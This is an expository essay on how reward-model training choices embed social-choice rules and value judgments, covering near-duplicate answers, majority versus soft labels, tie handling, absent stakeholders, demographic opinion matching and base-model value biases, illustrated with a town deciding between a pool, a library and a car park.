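Chatbot training data is especially likely to contain near-duplicates. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the answers that annotators compare usually come from a language model, which tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding one more near-copy of an answer can noticeably change the scores learned by standard reward learning. For example, they used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average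 score in the original data, but those that focused on art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues say that the example doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If the possible answers fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third answer is added, it takes most of that answer's weight. The two together get 0.42, and the others get 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies leaves the scores almost the same under this weighting, and the scores in the Paris example also stayed almost the same.

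The remedy requires a measure of how close two answers are, and Halpern and colleagues note that the remedy's guarantee holds only relative to that measure. Two descriptions of a pool that differ only by the words "with step-free access" are nearly identical as text, but that difference determines whether a resident who uses a wheelchair can use the pool. Whoever picks the measure therefore decides which differences between outcomes are too small to matter.

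### What happens when annotators disagree

So far the developer has trained on *soft preference rates*, which record that the library beat the pool by three votes to two. Many developers instead record only the majority winner of each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on these labels leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. With the five residents and one plan of each kind, the two rules choose different winners.

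| | Soft rates: average win rate | Majority labels: contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 60% | 2 |
| Pool | 70% | 1 |
| Car park | 20% | 0 |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern. The Borda rule picks red although three of five people prefer blue, and the paper calls this result counterintuitive. That is debatable, because the other two people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red below second. Neither rule uses the strength of anyone's preference, so either can fail to pick the plan with the highest total utility.

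Majority votes make sense when annotators are looking for a correct answer. If each of five annotators independently gets a factual question wrong 20% of the time, the majority gets it wrong only 6% of the time. But if the five are expressing what they want, a majority vote discards Dan and Eve's wishes, and the reward model learns to assign high confidence to one option even though the town is split. A developer who uses majority votes has therefore assumed that disagreement is error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the broader claim that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

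Developers can often afford only one annotator per pair. Dong and colleagues cite a result that training on such data follows the majority on each pair, but here the majority is a single annotator's choice. If a randomly chosen resident judges each of the three pairs, the library comes first 36% of the time and the pool 40%. In the remaining 24%, all three plans tie because the labels form a cycle. A network that learns from many similar pairs will average out some of this luck, which brings it back towards soft rates.

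The developer must also decide how to count ties. Suppose that of 100 residents, 35 prefer the pool, 25 prefer the library and 40 find them equally good. If the developer discards the ties, the pool wins 58% of the remaining choices and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.34. Counting each tie as half a vote for each plan gives 55% and a gap of 0.20. The pool wins either way, but discarding the ties makes the gap two-thirds larger, which matters to anyone who wants to add it to something else.

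A simulation in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) suggests that the voting rule matters more when the voters are more diverse. Freedman simulated annotators with the moral outlooks of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, formed them into juries of 30, and had each jury choose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the same answer usually won under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine. When they came from all three centuries, this happened in one case out of three. There were few cases, and Freedman set the jurors' moral weights by hand. But two of the rules, Borda and Copeland, disagreed even though no one had arranged the votes to produce a disagreement, for example when the twenty-first-century jury voted on marriage.

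### Those who are never asked

The pool will last for decades, and many of the people who will swim in it aren't born yet. The data reflects their interests only as far as today's annotators consider them. Economists weigh future benefits explicitly, using a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay. Suppose one plan brings 100 units of utility now and another brings 300 units in fifty years. At a rate of 3%, the later benefit counts as 68 units and the first plan is better, but at 1% it counts as 182 units and the second plan is better. A developer who trains a reward model on residents' choices never has to pick a rate, but the model will still have one, set by how far ahead the annotators looked. It will give no weight to benefits more than ten years away if none of the annotators thought beyond that.

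Animals are in a similar position. If bats live on the plot, the reward model gives their welfare whatever weight the residents' choices imply. This is consistent if utility means the satisfaction of human preferences, but it is a serious omission for a utilitarian who, like Edgeworth, wants to include every sentient being. People from the next town, whose pool might close when a new one opens, could have answered questions, but the developer recruited only residents.

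Annotators can judge on behalf of those who are absent from the training data, but they would be judging lives they haven't lived. A sighted person who rates blindness already does this, and someone who rates the life of a bat, or of a person in 2150, has even less evidence of what that life is like.

One partial solution is to keep replacing the annotators. Freedman proposes a jury drawn from people recruited over the last few years, with older members dropping out, and proves a limit on how far it can lag behind a changing population. If the population's values move by at most δ a year, being out of date adds at most 2δ of error to a jury recruited evenly over five years. Recruiting over a shorter period would reduce this lag but leave fewer jurors to represent the population. Frequent updating helps with decisions that people can revise, but it can't help the first generation affected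 by an irreversible decision.

### Whose views the finished models carry

Researchers can also test whose opinions a finished model matches. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from American opinion surveys. Freedman cites their work as evidence that language models systematically underrepresent some demographic and ideological groups. A year later, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a collection of about 27,000 exchanges between people and language models, with details such as each person's age, religion and region.

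*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used both datasets to examine seven openly available reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these scores into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people who had given each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For all PRISM respondents together, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The models tended to match the same OpinionQA groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of groups, and the best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that instructions to favour a particular group's views could overcome these tendencies.

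A weakness of the method is that it converts a reward model's scores into percentages as if the scores had a fixed unit, which they don't. If two answers differ by 0.4 points, the conversion gives 60% and 40%. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the order unchanged but gives 98% and 2%, and the match with a public that splits 60 to 40 falls from 1 to 0.62. Some of the difference between the best and worst models may therefore reflect how widely their scores are spread. The consistent ranking of groups could have a similar cause, because a group whose members disagree with each other will look closer to any model whose scores are close together.

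*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the scores. The study examined how much a reward model inherits from its *base model*, the general-purpose language model that a developer adapts to predict annotators' choices. It tested ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, on 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then compared how each model ranked words about personal goals, such as freedom and success, and words about relationships, such as love and family.

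The Llama-based models ranked words about personal goals higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random value from the higher-ranking group would exceed one from the lower-ranking group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The difference was clearer at the top of the rankings. On average, the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about personal goals, while those in the Llama-based models included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about personal goals.

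The base models showed the same difference before any preference training. To test whether this caused the difference in the reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

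Because only the base model varied, this is strong evidence that the base model caused the difference. It is weaker evidence about decisions, since ranking single words is far from ranking plans for a town. Even so, a developer scoring care homes by safety, freedom and company might get different exchange rates between these qualities from the same annotators by starting from a different base model. The experiment shows that a reward model can contain preferences that are not in the data collected for it. Lambert and colleagues had listed the contrary assumption among those that developers take for granted.

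### Whether learning hides the choices

A sceptic could argue that machine learning has moved the old moral questions into the training data, where nobody examines them. The AI Safety Book, which is sympathetic to wellbeing functions, acknowledges that anyone building a general wellbeing function must take a stance on three such questions: how to weigh short-run pain against long-run happiness, how much future people's happiness counts, and how much risk to accept. A developer can take these stances without noticing. For example, a function trained on ratings of single moments will probably score an evening of revision below an evening of television, so choosing that data answers the first question in favour of the short run.

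The review by Smart and colleagues supports the charge that researchers leave such matters unstated. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% named no particular group whose values a system should follow. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% maximised some form of utility.

Those percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues chose papers that cite four influential works and were published by 2024, so the review doesn't cover recent practice. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. If each had answered "no" at random 79% of the time, they would have agreed about 67% of the time. The figures on annotators conflict. The review reports that 29 papers gave the number of annotators, and that 77% of the papers that used human annotators did not. These can't both be right, because they imply that about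 126 papers used human annotators, and the review covers only 94. The finding that few papers name a group is more reliable, because only a very large error could reduce the 91% that don't to a minority.

The best reply to the sceptic is that people who decide by intuition also favour some groups and forget others, and nobody can inspect how they did it. A council can't rerun last year's debate with different councillors, but a developer who keeps the data can retrain the reward model with different annotators, a different question or a different treatment of ties, and see whether the winning plan changes. Two defensible versions of each of four such choices give sixteen models to train. If fifteen of them rank the pool first, the council needn't settle which versions are right. If the models split evenly, and the split follows the choice of annotators, the council knows it has to debate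 which annotators to use.

Developers can also replace an unstated default with an explicit rule. In Freedman's design, each annotator has a personal reward model, a jury of these models ranks the possible answers, and a published voting rule picks the winner. Anyone can check how each juror ranked the answers and which one would have won under another rule. Her moral assumptions are easy to find because she printed the weights she gave each century. So far she has tested the design only on simulated people.

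Another option is to publish the principles that a system should follow, as the AI company Anthropic does, so that people can see what they might object to. But as Halpern and colleagues observe, a list of principles is itself made by combining people's views, and someone still has to use judgment when two principles conflict. Publishing principles is also different from auditing a system. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives based on the company's claim about its principles, without any independent evaluation of the approach.

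Such openness seems to be the exception. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously, and had not always documented how they adjusted for differences between annotators. There has been progress since then, as developers have made some reward models public. Elle was able to examine seven of these, and Christian and colleagues ten. Outsiders can't run the same tests on a model that a company keeps private. Some disclosures take only a sentence, as when OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that their training had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with human values in general.

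Retraining can test only the choices that someone thinks to vary. A developer who had carefully varied the annotators, the questions and the voting rule in 2023 could easily have used the same base model every time. All sixteen reward models might then have agreed because they shared a base model rather than because of anything about the town.
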